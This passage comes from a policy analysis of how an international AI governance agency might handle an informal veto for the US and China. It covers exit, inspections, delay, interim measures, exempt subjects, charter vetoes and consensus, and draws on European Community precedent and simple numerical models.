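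Another objection is that if an AI power can leave whenever it likes, each claim of a vital interest becomes an ultimatum, which the other members honour for fear that it will leave. They could not then refuse even a weak claim, so the agency would in effect have a legal veto.

But easy exit also makes joining less dangerous. A government that loses a vote can leave instead of complying, so its loss is never greater than the loss from leaving. If leaving meant a loss of 60, L would be 60 instead of 200, the expected loss would be 4.8, and joining would be worth 5.2 a year with no veto. This may be the simplest explanation of why states often accept majority voting in organisations they can quit on short notice, such as WAICO.

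The reply works only for losses that a government can undo by leaving. An AI power that stopped a large training run for a year might lose its lead to a rival. If inspectors had copied its methods, leaving would not make them secret again. For such decisions, L stays high however easy it is to leave.

Inspections are a particular problem because they mainly affect the country most likely to claim a vital interest. A cut in wheat prices affected farmers in all six countries, and Germany was only the most reluctant, but a decision to inspect a Chinese data centre would mainly affect China. If China successfully claimed a vital interest, the United States would no longer know whether China was complying and would have less reason to comply itself, so one claim could destroy most of what both countries joined for.

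A refusal to be inspected would give the other members some reason for suspicion, as defenders of an informal veto could argue, but it would tell them less than they needed to know, because a government with an illegal training run and one with an innocent military secret would refuse in the same words. It would be better to keep inspections outside the veto and negotiate beforehand what inspectors may see and copy. Such rules would reduce the state's loss from an inspection without letting it block one.

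The last objection is that delay would weaken limits on AI. The Community could tolerate delay because the old terms usually stayed in force, as they did for fishing during Britain's veto of 1978. In AI, an unchanged limit on computation would become less effective as developers learned to build equivalent models with less. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a limit left in place during six months of talks would by the end permit models that would have needed about 1.7 times as much computation at the start.

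In an emergency, the right to delay a decision even briefly can amount to a veto. Suppose the board wants to halt a training run that has four weeks left. If a claim of vital interest obliged the members to keep talking for a "reasonable time", the run would finish before they voted. The claimant would get everything it wanted even under the narrow reading of the 1966 text, in which a vote eventually follows. The only good solution is to let the agency act while the talks continue, which protects safety but takes away much of what the veto offers.

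### Design choices

Four features could limit the damage an informal veto does. Most would also make the veto less attractive to an AI power, so an agency would have to decide how far to adopt each one.

The least demanding condition on a veto is that the claimant give written reasons. In *Knowing the Limits*, Kleine quotes a German foreign ministry official who warned during the argument with France that majority voting would be finished if a government could stop a vote without justifying itself or obtaining the others' approval. A claimant should also have to show that its interest relates to the decision, as France and Ireland required from 1983. This would stop the United States and China from using safety rules as leverage in their disputes over tariffs, chips and Taiwan.

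Requiring reasons works best if the reasons are public. Kleine and Schramm find that European leaders are more likely to enforce their informal norms when the issue is politically prominent at home, and that governments are more likely to exploit those norms when it is not. A claimant could publish a summary of its reasons and give the secret details only to the judge. It could still hide a bad reason behind the word "security", but it would have to do so in public, and repeatedly if it made claims often.

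Referring a vital-interest claim to national leaders with a deadline would test whether it was serious, because a president or party leader would have to spend time on it. The emergency brakes in the Lisbon Treaty allow four months, which is too long for a fast-moving technology. Thirty days might be enough, since leaders can settle most of these disputes quickly once they know the facts.

The length of the deadline matters less than what happens when it passes. If the proposal lapses, the claimant has a full veto and just has to wait, but if it takes effect automatically, the claimant gains only a month. An intermediate solution is to return the proposal to the board for a vote, which the claimant would win if it still had the support of seven others. This would keep the promise informal, limit the harm from delay and make each ally decide knowing what the leaders had said to each other.

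Interim measures would stop a claimant from winning by delay. The agency's technical staff could freeze a disputed training run or apply a temporary limit until the members decided. But an AI power could outlast the thirty-day emergency limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the measure stayed in force until the members replaced it, like the Commission's 1985 cut in cereal prices, failure to agree would no longer favour the claimant.

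Some subjects should be exempt from the veto. Inspections are the clearest case, and the agency might add accident investigations and the duty to report accidents. The list would need careful drafting, because governments would argue about which category a proposal belonged to, as Britain did over working hours.

The first example can show how much an AI power would lose from these choices. Suppose a quarter of its expected loss comes from subjects the veto doesn't cover, or that interim measures cause a quarter of the usual loss even when its claim succeeds. Suppose also that interim measures halve the harm from delay.

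| Arrangement | Expected loss | Cost of delay | Yearly value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal veto on everything | 4 | 2 | +4 |
| Some subjects excluded | 7 | 2 | +1 |
| Interim measures | 7 | 1 | +2 |
| Both | 9.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

Either feature alone leaves joining worthwhile for an AI power, but together they make it slightly worse than staying out. Excluding subjects from the veto is enough by itself to make joining the worse choice once those subjects account for more than a third of the expected loss. That could easily happen, because inspections and limits on training are the decisions an AI power has most reason to fear.

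More reliable allies would help only up to a point. If the others honoured every claim, joining with both features would be worth 2 a year, but no informal promise is that dependable. Reducing the loss itself would probably be easier, through strict secrecy rules for inspectors and temporary measures that apply equally to both AI powers. An American company that has to pause for a month loses much less if its Chinese competitors have to pause too.

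### Comparison with a charter veto, weighted votes and consensus

An AI power could be certain of a veto written into the charter. With h equal to 1 and the loss from delay still 2, joining would be worth 8 a year in the first example, twice as much as with the informal veto. An AI power would therefore always ask for a charter veto if it could get one, and the informal veto matters only if the other members refuse. Governments have accepted such a privilege before. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that most of the UN adopted majority voting after the Second World War, but the permanent members of the Security Council received vetoes. They still have them eighty years later, which is a good reason for other governments to prefer an informal veto that can fade.

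Weighted votes suit an organisation with one dominant member better than one with two rivals. Under a two-thirds rule, a state needs more than a third of the votes to block a decision alone. If the United States and China each had that much, together they would hold more than two-thirds and could pass anything they agreed on. An 85 per cent threshold would ease the problem, because each would need only a little over 15 per cent to block a decision, but any group of smaller states with the same total could also block decisions.

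China says it prefers consensus, which would protect the United States equally well. But all 21 members could block decisions, so losses from delay would be greater. On the figures used here, an AI power would prefer consensus to the informal veto unless its losses from delay exceeded 6 a year. Consensus may also be less equal than it sounds. Stone notes that in the G-7 it worked differently from unanimity, because the other governments tended to defer to American proposals.

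WAICO's members could develop an informal veto without announcing one, by deciding whenever China objected that they had not yet exhausted every effort to agree. Even on technical cooperation, the first proposal that most members want and China opposes would show whether they are prepared to outvote an AI power and, if they do, whether it stays in the organization.
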